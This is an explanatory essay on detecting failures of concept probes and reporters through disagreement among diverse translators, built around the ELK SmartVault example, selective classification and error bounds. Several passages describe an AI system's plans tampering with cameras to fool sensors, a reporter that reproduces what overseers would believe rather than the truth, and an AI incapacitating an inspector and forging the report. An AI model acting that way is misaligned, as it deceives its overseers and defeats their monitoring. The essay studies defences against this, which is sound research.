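# Disagreement among diverse concept translators as a sign that a human-AI concept mapping has broken down

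## Concept translators and the states where they stop working

A concept translator is any function that takes an AI model's internal state and returns an answer about a human concept, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault or whether a prompt is malicious. Researchers build translators because people can't directly read the long list of numbers that makes up a model's internal state, and because the model's visible output can look fine even when the state indicates a problem. They fit a translator to examples where people already know the right answer. Many different translators can fit those examples equally well and still give different answers on other states. One proposal is therefore to train several translators that differ from one another and treat disagreement among them as a warning that the mapping from the model's states to the human concept may have broken down.

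The simplest translators in common use are probes, which are usually linear. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes how they are made. A researcher picks a layer of the network, records the vector of activations (the numbers the network computes there) for each input, and trains a linear classifier to predict some property of the input from that vector. Each probe answers one fixed question. In 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced a more flexible kind of translator, LatentQA, in which a language model learns to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues widened the range of training material in *Activation Oracles* (2025). Their oracle is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study, with activation vectors inserted at reserved positions in its prompt, as *When Activation Oracles Learn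 Not to Read* (2026) explains. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists as an open challenge how to tell whether such a system explains the information in the activations or exploits shortcuts.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduces the problem with a story about a vault. The problem is now called ELK, after the report's title. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI system operates them. The core of that system is the predictor, the model whose internal states people will want to read. The predictor takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. A search procedure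 runs many candidate sequences through it and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best.

Some of these sequences are far too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted footage would look as good as if the real diamond were still in the vault. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that still works when the sequences are good enough to fool every sensor. They start by assuming that the predictor got the footage right. If it forecast a diamond on camera because of the tampering, something in its internal state must reflect the tampering.

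The owner could get that information with a reporter, a concept translator that takes the predictor's internal state and a natural-language question and outputs an answer. In the ELK report, the reporter is a second output head on the predictor, so it shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is happening. People can train it only on questions they can answer confidently. Christiano and colleagues suggest scenarios in which a weak AI controls the actuators, so that any tampering is obvious to the people watching. They hope a reporter that does well on these scenarios will also answer correctly about scenarios nobody can follow.

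### Two reporters with the same training score

That hope can fail even if every label is correct. To show how, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both model the world with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that mark which variable depends on which. They concede that real networks are messier, but they think a general solution has to handle the simple case too.

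The desired reporter is the direct translator, which computes each variable in the human's net from variables in the predictor's net. For example, the human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country", while the predictor's net has a separate variable for what occupies each point in space. The direct translator loops over the points, finds the diamond, and sets the human's variable to match. The other reporter, the human simulator, takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and runs the human's inference process to work out what a human would believe after seeing them.

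*ELK prize results*, from a later Alignment Research Center contest, contrasts the two reporters on a pair of worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds because its inputs are the same. The direct translator answers "yes" in the first world and "no" in the second.

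Wherever people label correctly, though, the two translators give the same answers and so get the same training loss, and gradient descent could find either one. Labelling mistakes would push training towards the wrong one, the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes and so gets a lower loss.

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot precisely specify what the direct translator's functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's variables and the human's variables both correspond somehow to reality, and that the direct translator chains the two correspondences together.

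### When a translation is sound

The theory of causal abstraction gives one exact account of that correspondence. It compares a fine-grained causal model $M$ (here the predictor's network, with each activation as a variable) with a coarse model $M^*$ whose variables are human concepts. A map $\tau$ translates states of $M$ into states of $M^*$, and a map $\omega$ pairs each intervention $I$ on the network, such as overwriting some activations, with an intervention $\omega(I)$ on the human model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, require that $\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(M_I)) = \mathrm{Solve}(M^*_{\omega(I)})$ for every intervention that $\omega$ covers, where Solve returns the states that satisfy a model's equations. Intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening. Suppose someone overwrites the activations for the diamond's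 position with the values they take after a theft, and lets the rest of the predictor run. A sound translator then returns what a person would conclude on hearing that the diamond is gone, including that the owner will find an empty pedestal on opening the vault. A translator that reads "diamond present" off the predicted picture fails this test, because if the intervention also switches the camera to a recording, the translator still answers "present" while the predictor's state leads to an empty pedestal.

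The condition is weaker than it seems if the map is unrestricted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, any algorithm can align perfectly with any deep network if there is no limit on how the network may encode the algorithm's variables. In the paper's experiments, even randomly initialised networks gave near-perfect alignment scores, and the learned maps generalised to unseen test data, so a good held-out score does not rule out a spurious map. The translators therefore need some restriction, such as linearity, that the test itself does not supply.

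The condition can also hold for some states and interventions and fail for others. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives a small physical example with a model of an object's velocity, height and mass, and a coarser model of its energy. Interventions that set the mass break the correspondence between the two models, but excluding those interventions leaves a sensible abstraction.

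The training region of the predictor's state space contains the kinds of state for which trusted human labels exist. A translator's validity region contains the states on which its answers match the human concept, and a breakdown is a state outside that region. People know roughly where the training region ends because they collected the labels, but they cannot observe where the validity region ends.

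Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, measured something close to a validity region on a toy task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, to evaluate Boolean expressions with 64 possible inputs, and tested simple causal explanations of what one of its layers was computing. In the comparisons they describe, a single explanation held perfectly on at most half of the inputs. Switching between two explanations according to the input raised the share to 75 percent in one case and 88 percent in another. These explanations describe a computation in a tiny setting where one can check all 64 inputs, whereas the SmartVault's owner cannot check every case.

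For probes on language models, the evidence is less direct but comes from more realistic tasks. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a model's generated answer is correct. Correct and incorrect answers were partly separable in the hidden states when training and test data came from the same distribution, but the separation largely collapsed when the training data came from a different kind of task. Linear probes trained afresh on each distribution still did well, so the states still contained the information, but the relation between the states and correctness had changed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports that activation probes struggle with long contexts and conversations of many turns. Probes can also rely on the wrong features from the start. According to *Linear Probes Transfer*, Wang and colleagues found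 in 2026 that probes for malicious inputs relied on phrasing and trigger words, that simple word counts matched their performance, and that both failed on new distributions.

### Wrong answers, and questions with no answer

A concept mapping can break down in two ways. In the hacked camera case, the concept still clearly applies. The diamond is gone, as anyone who opened the vault would agree, and a translator that outputs "present" is wrong.

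In the other kind of breakdown, the concept itself gives no definite answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that has to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Whether the result is really a strawberry is unclear, because people never settled which arrangements of atoms count as one. The ship of Theseus, whose planks are gradually replaced until none of the originals is left, raises the same difficulty about sameness over time. In the SmartVault, a thief could swap the diamond's atoms one by one for new carbon atoms over many years. Inspecting the vault, however closely, would not settle whether "the diamond" is still there at the end.

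Christiano and colleagues set such border cases aside and ask only for right answers to unambiguous questions. They also point out that when a question has no clear answer, a nearby one often does. If someone replaces a chair piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06, it may be unclear whether it is the same chair, but it is false that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. Whether the strawberry on the plate came from a plant that grew from a seed also has a clear answer. A vault owner mostly cares about these questions of causal history anyway.

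For a warning system, both kinds of breakdown are reasons to stop relying on the translator. Christiano and colleagues similarly remark that once it is ambiguous whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. But the remedies differ. A better translator would fix the hacked camera case, but no translator can fix the strawberry case, where somebody has to decide how to extend the concept or else ask a different question. The formal theory allows for this, since Geiger and colleagues let the map $\tau$ be partial, meaning it can be undefined on some states, and they mention the option of sending those states to a special "undefined" symbol. A translator trained only on "yes" and "no" has no such symbol, so it outputs one of the two even when neither applies.

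### Four translators on two bits

In a simple example of the hacked-camera problem, the predictor's state consists of two bits. The first, *d*, is 1 if the diamond is present. The second, *c*, is 1 if the camera shows a diamond. People have labels only for states where *d* = *c*, meaning that the camera is accurate. A real training set would also contain some clumsy tampering that viewers can spot. Reading *c* as "a careful viewer would believe the diamond is present" accounts for those cases, but people still have no labels for states where *d* and *c* differ.

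There are 16 Boolean functions of two bits. The labels fix the answers on two of the four states and leave the other two free, so four of the functions fit the labels.

| State | Label | *d* | *c* | *d and c* | *d or c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0, *c* = 0: diamond gone, camera shows no diamond | no | no | no | no | no |
| *d* = 1, *c* = 1: diamond present, camera shows it | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
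| *d* = 0, *c* = 1: diamond gone, hacked camera shows one | none | no | yes | no | yes |
| *d* = 1, *c* = 0: diamond present, camera shows no diamond | none | yes | no | no | yes |

The translator *d* is the direct translator, whose validity region is all four states. The translator *c* is the human simulator, which is right only in the training region. "*d and c*" outputs "yes" only if the diamond is there and also looks to be there, so it is right about the hacked camera but wrong when the camera misses a diamond that is present. "*d or c*" has the opposite pattern. Christiano and colleagues describe how training could produce "*d or c*". A reporter under pressure to use little computation could output "yes" as soon as it has established either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so, whichever is quicker to work out. That reporter outputs "yes" when a thief has already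 hacked the camera.

Requiring a linear probe would not rule out any of the four functions, because each one compares a weighted sum of the two bits with a threshold: "*d and c*" is *d* + *c* > 1.5, "*d or c*" is *d* + *c* > 0.5, and the other two put all the weight on one bit. A majority vote would not help either, because the four split two against two on both unlabelled states. In this example *d* always has a value, so there are no cases like the strawberry, where the concept has none, and every breakdown is a wrong answer.

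### Uncertainty that more labels could remove

Training data are underspecified when several translators fit them equally well but behave differently elsewhere. The version space is the set of all translators in the allowed class that fit the labels, and here it has four elements. Someone with only these labels doesn't know which of the four to use, and so can't tell what to conclude about a hacked camera. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and more labels could remove it. Labeling the hacked-camera state "no" would eliminate *c* and "*d or c*". Labeling the state where the camera misses the diamond "yes" would then eliminate "*d and c*", leaving only *d*.

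Noise in the outcome need not make translators disagree. Suppose a thief tosses a coin to decide whether to take the diamond, and the predictor's state does not determine the result. A thousand labelled tosses would show that the probability is about one half, but would not help anyone predict the next toss. Well-trained translators would all output "50 percent". So a single translator's low confidence may reflect either noise or missing knowledge, while disagreement among translators that fit the same labels suggests that the labels do not determine the answer. Border cases like the strawberry do not fit well as either noise or missing knowledge. More labels there would record a convention adopted by the labellers, and translators might then agree on it.

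In the SmartVault, people cannot use the footage to label whether the diamond is safe, because footage from a hacked camera looks like footage of a safe diamond. An inspector could check in person, but Christiano and colleagues worry about the extreme case where the AI system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspector's report itself.

Comparing translators requires no new labels. An ensemble is a set of translators, called members, that all learned from the same labels. The proposal is to run every member on the current state and treat differing answers as a warning. Christiano and colleagues suggest a version of this in an appendix on what they would do in practice. They would train a diverse set of reporters and treat an action as problematic if any of them reports tampering. Agreement among all members guarantees a correct answer only under further assumptions, and ARC has since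 described cases in which every member could be a human simulator. Whether the ensemble gives a warning also depends on which members it contains. If they are *d* and *c*, their answers differ on the hacked camera, and the owner can reject the plan or have someone open the vault. If they are *c* and "*d or c*", both output "yes" and there is no warning.

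## What agreement and disagreement prove

Suppose several translators answer a yes-or-no question about one state of the predictor, and at least one of them is right. If they all give the same answer, that answer is correct, because it is also the right translator's answer. This is the whole argument for trusting agreement, and it holds for any number of translators, even if the state looks nothing like the training data. A shared failure, in which all the translators give the same wrong answer, can therefore happen only on a state where none of them is right.

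If two translators disagree, at least one is wrong, but the answers alone don't show which, and it may not be the one people were relying on. If the question has a definite answer, one of the two is right. If it has none, as with the strawberry made from scratch, neither "yes" nor "no" is right, so even a unanimous answer proves nothing.

The argument applies to each state separately, so the ensemble doesn't need to contain the direct translator. In the two-bit example, "*d and c*" and "*d or c*" are each wrong on one of the two unlabelled states, but they disagree on both, so an ensemble of just these two never gives a unanimous wrong answer.

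### What it takes to have a right member

Nobody can check directly whether some member is right on a new state, so people can only infer it from assumptions. Three assumptions together are sufficient. The first is that the class of allowed translators contains one that is correct on every state, and the second is that all the labels are correct. The correct translator then fits the labels, so it belongs to the version space. The third is that the ensemble represents the version space on the new state, meaning that every answer given by a translator in the version space is also given by some member. The correct answer is then among the members' answers, so if the members all agree, their answer is correct. For a yes-or-no question, two members can be enough on any single state, one for each answer.

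The two-bit example shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails. If the class contains only *c* and "*d or c*", both fit the labels and both output "yes" on the hacked camera. If the class contains all 16 functions but a hacked camera fools a labeller into labelling that state "yes", the wrong label eliminates *d* and "*d and c*", which output "no" there. The version space is then unanimous, because the two remaining functions both output "yes". If the class and the labels are both fine, two training runs may still happen to return *c* and "*d or c*". In all three cases, the vault's owner sees two members that agree.

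### Answering only where every translator agrees

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) works out the unanimity rule for classifiers that may refuse to answer. A selective classifier is a pair $(f, g)$, where $f$ is an ordinary classifier and $g(x)$ is the probability that it answers on input $x$. Its coverage $\Phi = E[g(X)]$ is the expected share of inputs that get an answer, and its risk is the average loss on those inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener focus mainly on rules whose risk is certain to be zero. Their rule takes any classifier from the version space and answers only where all classifiers in that space agree. They assume that the class contains the function that generates the labels, the labels are noise-free, and the labelled examples are independent draws from the same distribution as later inputs.

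The argument above shows that the rule has zero risk. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other rule with guaranteed zero risk can answer more often. Suppose another rule outputs "yes" on a state where one translator in the version space outputs "yes" and another outputs "no". Both translators fit every label, so the one that outputs "no" might be correct, in which case the rule is wrong. A rule that never errs must abstain wherever translators in the version space disagree. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives the best possible coverage as one minus the probability of this region of disagreement. The optimal rule differs from the common practice of refusing whenever a single classifier's confidence falls below a threshold.

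For a finite class $F$ on an input space $X$, with $m$ labelled examples, the coverage satisfies

$$\Phi \ge 1 - \frac{1}{m}\left((\ln 2)\,\min\{|F|, |X|\} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. To see why, take any set of classifiers that agree on at most a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the inputs. All of them can remain in the version space only if every labelled example lands where they agree, which has probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. There are at most $2^{|F|}$ such sets, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $2^{|F|}(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Setting a bound on this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the $|F|$ version of the formula.

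With two bits there are four possible inputs, so 100 random labels guarantee coverage of about 94 percent at $\delta = 0.05$. With twenty bits and all Boolean functions allowed, guaranteeing 95 percent coverage takes about 14.5 million labels by the same formula. The bound for ordinary learning, where the learner must answer every input, depends on the logarithm of $|F|$, while this one depends on $|F|$ itself. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that no better general bound exists, up to constant factors.

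In the SmartVault, the correctness of a unanimous answer does not depend on where the state came from. The coverage guarantee does, because it concerns only how often inputs that resemble the labelled examples get an answer. If every labelled example has an accurate camera, the theorem guarantees frequent answers on such examples, but not on strange states that a search procedure might find.

El-Yaniv and Wiener's results are less encouraging for infinite classes of classifiers, such as linear probes. In their example, inputs lie on two arcs in the plane that bulge towards each other, and a straight line between the arcs separates "yes" from "no". The region where all consistent lines agree on "yes" lies inside a polygon whose corners are labelled points on one arc. The polygon meets the arc only at those corners, so a new random point almost surely falls outside the region and the rule abstains,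 however many labels there are. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) cites a general criterion that, whatever the distribution, abstentions become a vanishing share of inputs if and only if the class's star number is finite. The star number is the largest number of points for which some classifier has, for each point, a rival that differs from it on that point alone. It is infinite in the arcs example because a line can separate any single point on an arc from the others.

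El-Yaniv and Wiener obtain a useful coverage guarantee for linear classifiers when the inputs come from an easier distribution, a finite mixture of Gaussians, though the guarantee worsens steeply with the number of dimensions. They also show how to test whether the version space of linear probes splits on a new state without training an ensemble. One adds the state to the training set with the label "yes" and checks whether a hyperplane can still separate the two labels, then repeats this with the label "no". If both checks succeed, the version space splits on that state. But a hyperplane in $k$ dimensions can separate $k+1$ points in general position under any labelling. With activation vectors of 4,000 entries and only 2,000 labelled examples, every new state would normally pass both checks, so the exact rule would flag nearly everything. If an ensemble of linear probes agrees on such data,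 the agreement comes from something other than the labels, such as the training procedure's preference for certain solutions.

Noise weakens the guarantee further. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) notes that avoiding mistakes is trivial when the target fits every label, but that with noisy labels the learner must match the target rather than the noise. El-Yaniv and Wiener's later paper, *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drops the assumption of a perfect classifier. It shows that, under a technical condition on the losses, a learner that may abstain can match the best classifier in its class, and the region where it abstains shrinks as labels accumulate. If the best translator in the class is a human simulator, matching it does not help the vault's owner. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists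 further reasons practical systems fall short of the ideal, including inherently ambiguous inputs and confidence scores that rank wrong answers above right ones.

### Requesting a label when the candidates differ

A search for highly rated plans doesn't draw its states at random, so a guarantee that tolerates arbitrary inputs would suit the SmartVault better. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) define one in *Knows What It Knows*. An adversary chooses the target function from a known class and then chooses every input. On each input, the learner must either give an answer within $\varepsilon$ of the truth or output "I don't know", in which case it receives a label. The probability of any inaccurate answer during a run must be at most $\delta$, and the number of "I don't know" outputs must stay below a fixed bound.

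An example from Li and colleagues shows why a single translator that fits the data isn't enough. An agent must find the lowest-cost path through a network in which each edge's cost is a weighted sum of three known features. The true weights, which the agent doesn't know, are [1, 2, 0]. After one trip along the middle path, the agent has seen that an edge with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with features [1, 0, 0] costs 1. The weights [1, 1, 1] fit both observations, but they put the top path at 14 and the middle path at 13, so the agent keeps taking the middle path and never discovers that the top one costs 12. A more careful algorithm works out which costs the data determine. An edge with features [0, 1, 1] must cost 2, because its features are the difference between those of the two observed edges. The features [0, 0, 1] are not a linear combination of the observed ones, so different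 weights that fit the data give different costs, and the algorithm outputs "I don't know".

For a finite class and noise-free labels, Li and colleagues give an enumeration algorithm that extends the unanimity rule by requesting labels. It keeps the whole version space, answers when all remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise requests the label and removes every hypothesis that the label contradicts. Each request removes at least one hypothesis, so the algorithm makes at most $|H|-1$ requests for a class $H$. With the four remaining translators in the two-bit example, it would make at most two requests, one for each unlabelled state.

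Restricting the learner to a small class of rules can greatly reduce the number of labels it requests. Li and colleagues imagine a bar with $n$ regular patrons, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is present unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. An algorithm that memorises the outcome for each possible crowd may need $2^n$ labels, or about a million for 20 patrons. One that considers only the possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker needs at most $n(n-1)$, which is 380. Some simple classes still require many labels. For rules that require several of $n$ conditions to hold together, a learner that may guess makes at most $n+1$ mistakes, but one that may never guess wrongly can need a number of labels that grows exponentially with $n$.

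The enumeration algorithm could discover that the target is outside its class if its version space became empty, but when answers are yes-or-no, its own requests can't empty it. The algorithm requests a label only when its remaining hypotheses disagree, so at least one survives whichever label comes back. When they all give the same wrong answer, the algorithm gives that answer without requesting the label that would expose the mistake.

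Deleting every hypothesis that contradicts a label is also too harsh when the labels are noisy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, replaced deletion with weights. Their imitator learns to act like a demonstrator whose choices may be random. It gives each candidate model of the demonstrator a posterior weight, ranks the models, and keeps those whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of all models ranked as high or higher. For each action it then takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns:

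$$\pi^i(a) = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi^\alpha} \pi'(a).$$

If the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than one, and the imitator lets the demonstrator choose with the remaining probability. Suppose one kept model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The minimums are 0.6 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7, so the demonstrator chooses 30 percent of the time.

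Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the kept models forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its initial weight. They also prove that requests become rare, since the expected sum of the cubed request probabilities over all time is at most $|A|\,\alpha^{-3}(24/w + 12)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. While the true model is kept, events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator are also unlikely under the imitator, although the bound on their probability under the imitator falls only slowly as they become rarer under the demonstrator. These results do not need the environment to restart after a mistake, a requirement in earlier formal work on imitation.

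In a toy example with about half a million models, 17 actions and $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the proven limit on the sum of cubes is about $10^{50}$ if all models start with equal weight. The limit grows with roughly the fourth power of $1/w$ when $\alpha$ shrinks in proportion to $w$, so doubling the number of equally weighted models makes it about 16 times larger. The imitator made only about 487 requests over 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs. This was far better than the guarantee, at least in an example where the true model was in the class. The guarantee requires the true model to be in the class, which Cohen and colleagues call a main weakness because a computational model of a demonstrator will never match the real one exactly.

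In all these results, "correct" means in agreement with whatever generates the labels. If a person watching the footage supplies every label, including the ones a learner requests later, then the human simulator is the correct translator. A guarantee about the diamond itself requires someone to open the vault and label what is there.

### A repainted wall

A larger class is more likely to contain a correct translator, but its translators also disagree more. Adding a third bit *w* to the two-bit example, with *w* = 1 if someone has repainted the vault's walls, gives eight states and 256 Boolean functions. The walls kept their old colour throughout training, so both labelled states have *w* = 0. The labels fix the answer on those two states and leave six free, so $2^6 = 64$ translators fit the labels. On each free state, exactly half of these translators output "yes".

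| State (*d*, *c*, *w*) | Situation | "Yes" among all 64 | "Yes" among the 4 that ignore *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | labelled "no" | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | labelled "yes" | 64 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 0 | diamond gone, hacked camera | 32 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | diamond present, camera misses it | 32 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | diamond gone, camera accurate, new paint | 32 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | diamond present, camera accurate, new paint | 32 | 4 |
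| 0, 1, 1 | diamond gone, hacked camera, new paint | 32 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | diamond present, camera misses it, new paint | 32 | 2 |

The translators split 32–32 both when the wall has been repainted and the diamond is safe, and when the diamond has been stolen behind a hacked camera. Because the votes are identical, no way of counting them can separate the two cases. By El-Yaniv and Wiener's optimality result, if any of the 64 translators could be correct, no rule can answer on the repainted wall without risking an error. The problem gets worse with more irrelevant details. With ten bits that never varied in training, there are 4,096 states, and the translators in the unrestricted version space all agree on only the two labelled ones.

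Restricting the class to translators that ignore *w* leaves the four from the original example. They agree wherever the camera is accurate, whatever the colour of the walls, and still split on every state where the camera is wrong, so the useless alarm is gone. But somebody had to know that paint has nothing to do with whether the diamond is there, which could not be learned from the labels.

Restricting the class to linear probes would not have been enough, because they can raise the same alarm. The rule *d* + *c* − 2*w* > 1 fits both labels and outputs "no" on a safe diamond in a repainted vault. A restriction can also be too strict. If the class contains only translators that ignore both *d* and *w*, the one translator that fits the labels is *c*, the human simulator, so there is never any disagreement.

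### How far translators can diverge outside the training region

Real activations vary continuously, so the question becomes how far apart two translators can move as a state gets further from the training data. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, define a measure of this for a class of functions $F$. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the training support, the set of inputs that can occur in training. The extrapolation uncertainty at distance $\delta$ is

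$$U_F(\delta) = \sup_{x':\, d(x', \mathcal{X}) \le \delta}\;\; \sup_{\substack{f, f' \in F \\ f = f' \text{ on } \mathcal{X}}} |f(x') - f'(x')|.$$

This is the most that two functions in the class can differ at any point within $\delta$ of the support if they agree everywhere on the support. It doesn't depend on the randomness of a finite sample, so more data from the same training region can't reduce it.

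For $L$-Lipschitz functions, which can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the uncertainty is $2L\delta$, because two functions that agree at the edge of the support can then diverge, one rising by $L\delta$ and the other falling by $L\delta$. This limit gives a radius within which all translators must give the same answer. Suppose all translators that fit the labels give a score of 2 at some point in the training region, a positive score means "yes", and $L$ is 0.5. At distance $\delta$ from that point, their scores lie between $2 - 0.5\delta$ and $2 + 0.5\delta$, so they all answer "yes" at distances below 4. That answer is correct if the true translator also obeys the limit $L$. But in the SmartVault, a small change in the state might separate a real diamond from a good fake, and then a small $L$ would exclude the correct translator.

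For functions that only have to be monotone, meaning that they never reverse direction as an input increases, the uncertainty is infinite, because two of them can agree on the support and diverge without limit just past its edge. For linear functions it is zero, but Shen and Meinshausen assume training inputs that vary in every direction. The repainted wall example doesn't meet that assumption, which is why linear rules could disagree there. If *w* is always 0 in training, its coefficient can take any value, and two linear functions that agree on all the training data can differ as soon as *w* changes.

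Shen and Meinshausen's air-quality experiment illustrates this with neural networks. They trained networks to predict one pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the readings and ten random starting points for each network size. The networks trained with ordinary regression fitted the training range about equally well, but their predictions scattered widely beyond it, and deeper networks scattered more. When the same architectures were trained with Shen and Meinshausen's method, their predictions stayed close together and close to the data for some distance past the training range. The method learns the whole distribution of outcomes and works best if the noise enters before the nonlinear function, because noisy training outcomes then carry some information about outcomes beyond the training range. The method's stronger assumptions narrowed the disagreement, and they were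 roughly right on this dataset. Shen and Meinshausen also mention that the scatter of ordinary networks could be used to estimate uncertainty.

### Translators with no restriction at all

The broadest class of translators contains every function of the predictor's state. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that unrestricted maps can align any algorithm with any network. Their proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves all the information about the input. Under that assumption, any function of the input is also a function of the layer's state. An unrestricted translator can therefore recover the footage and the actions from the state and compute its answer from scratch, regardless of how the predictor uses the same information. For any unlabelled input, one such translator outputs "yes" and another outputs "no", so an ensemble of all such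 translators would raise an alarm on every unlabelled input.

The theorem proves only that the maps exist, and the paper describes them as a form of extreme overfitting. Its experiments also compare maps of different complexity. One task was to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. A language model with 410 million parameters began to do this well only around training step 3,000, but a sufficiently complex map aligned the model almost perfectly with an algorithm for the task at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy broadly followed the model's performance. Requiring the maps to be linear therefore excluded many spurious ones here, but it may also exclude correct ones, depending on how the model encodes the concept.

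To translate between the predictor and English, a reporter needs what logicians call an interpretation, which pairs words with parts of the predictor's state. Training rewards any interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true. One such interpretation pairs "diamond" with whatever represents diamonds in the predictor. Another might pair it with the representation of eggs and change the pairings of other words so that every labelled sentence is still true. More labels would rule out many such accidental matches.

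More labels would not rule out an interpretation that a reporter constructs to fit them. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation, and logicians have general procedures for constructing one. A reporter could work out what the teacher would answer and then construct a dictionary that makes this answer true of the predictor's state. Each answer would be a faithful translation under that dictionary but no more informative than the human simulator's. Two reporters can also agree on every question while their dictionaries have nothing in common, so their agreement is evidence about the answers and not about how either one reads the state. To exclude contrived dictionaries, people need some constraint from the predictor's own structure in addition to the teacher's labels.

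### Bounding the error rate from unlabelled states

Sometimes it is enough to know how often one translator will be wrong in a new setting, without knowing on which states. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, bound this rate using labelled examples from the old setting and unlabelled ones from the new. Let $S$ be the source distribution, where labels exist, and $T$ the target distribution, where they don't. Let $\epsilon_D(h, h')$ be the share of inputs from a distribution $D$ on which classifiers $h$ and $h'$ differ. The disagreement discrepancy is

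$$\Delta(h, h') = \epsilon_T(h, h') - \epsilon_S(h, h').$$

Write $\hat h$ for the translator in use and $y^*$ for the true labelling function. By definition, the error of $\hat h$ on the target is its error on the source plus $\Delta(\hat h, y^*)$. Nobody can compute that last term without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic $h'$, a second classifier that agrees with $\hat h$ on the source as much as possible and disagrees with it on the target as much as possible. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the truth's, then

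$$\epsilon_T(\hat h, y^*) \le \epsilon_S(\hat h, y^*) + \Delta(\hat h, h').$$

With finite samples, the bound holds with high probability after an allowance for sampling error.

The condition $\Delta(\hat h, y^*) \le \Delta(\hat h, h')$ is the assumption that no one can test, because testing it would require knowing the target error. It holds if the truth is in the critic's class and training finds the best critic, and it can hold even if the truth is outside the class. Rosenfeld and Garg find it plausible because the critic is trained to disagree with $\hat h$ on the target, while the true labels were not chosen to do so. However, training maximises a smoother stand-in for the discrepancy. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines whether, even with unlimited data, maximising such a stand-in leads to the same critic as maximising the discrepancy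 itself. If the critic doesn't reach the maximum discrepancy, the bound may be too low.

Suppose the SmartVault's owner relies on the human simulator *c*, which makes no errors on the labelled states. Suppose also that a hacked camera hides a theft on 10 percent of the target states and is accurate on the rest. If the critic can be any function of *d* and *c*, the best critic disagrees with the human simulator on exactly the hacked states. The discrepancy, the bound and the human simulator's true error are then all 10 percent.

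Suppose that half the target states also have repainted walls, independently of the hacking, and that the critic may use *w*. It can then disagree with the human simulator on every state that is repainted or hacked, so the bound rises to 55 percent while the true error stays at 10 percent. If instead the critic's class contains only *c* and "*d or c*", no critic differs from the human simulator on any of these states, and the bound is zero. The true error is still 10 percent, but no one could detect it from the unlabelled data.

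## How members are made to differ

A pair like *c* and "*d or c*" misses a hacked camera, so an ensemble needs a training method that produces translators with different answers on unlabelled states. The simplest method is to train the same network several times, with new random starting weights and a new data order each time, which produces a deep ensemble. Averaging its members' answers is usually more accurate on ordinary test data than using a single network. But when the labels are consistent with several different translators, the members tend to learn the same one.

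### The same easy feature in every run

Neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the labels, even if a more complex feature predicts them equally well. This is called simplicity bias. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it by training a network on pictures of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour, so that colour and shape predicted the label equally well. On digits with random colours, the network got 12.3 percent right, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing, because it had learned the colours and almost nothing about the shapes.

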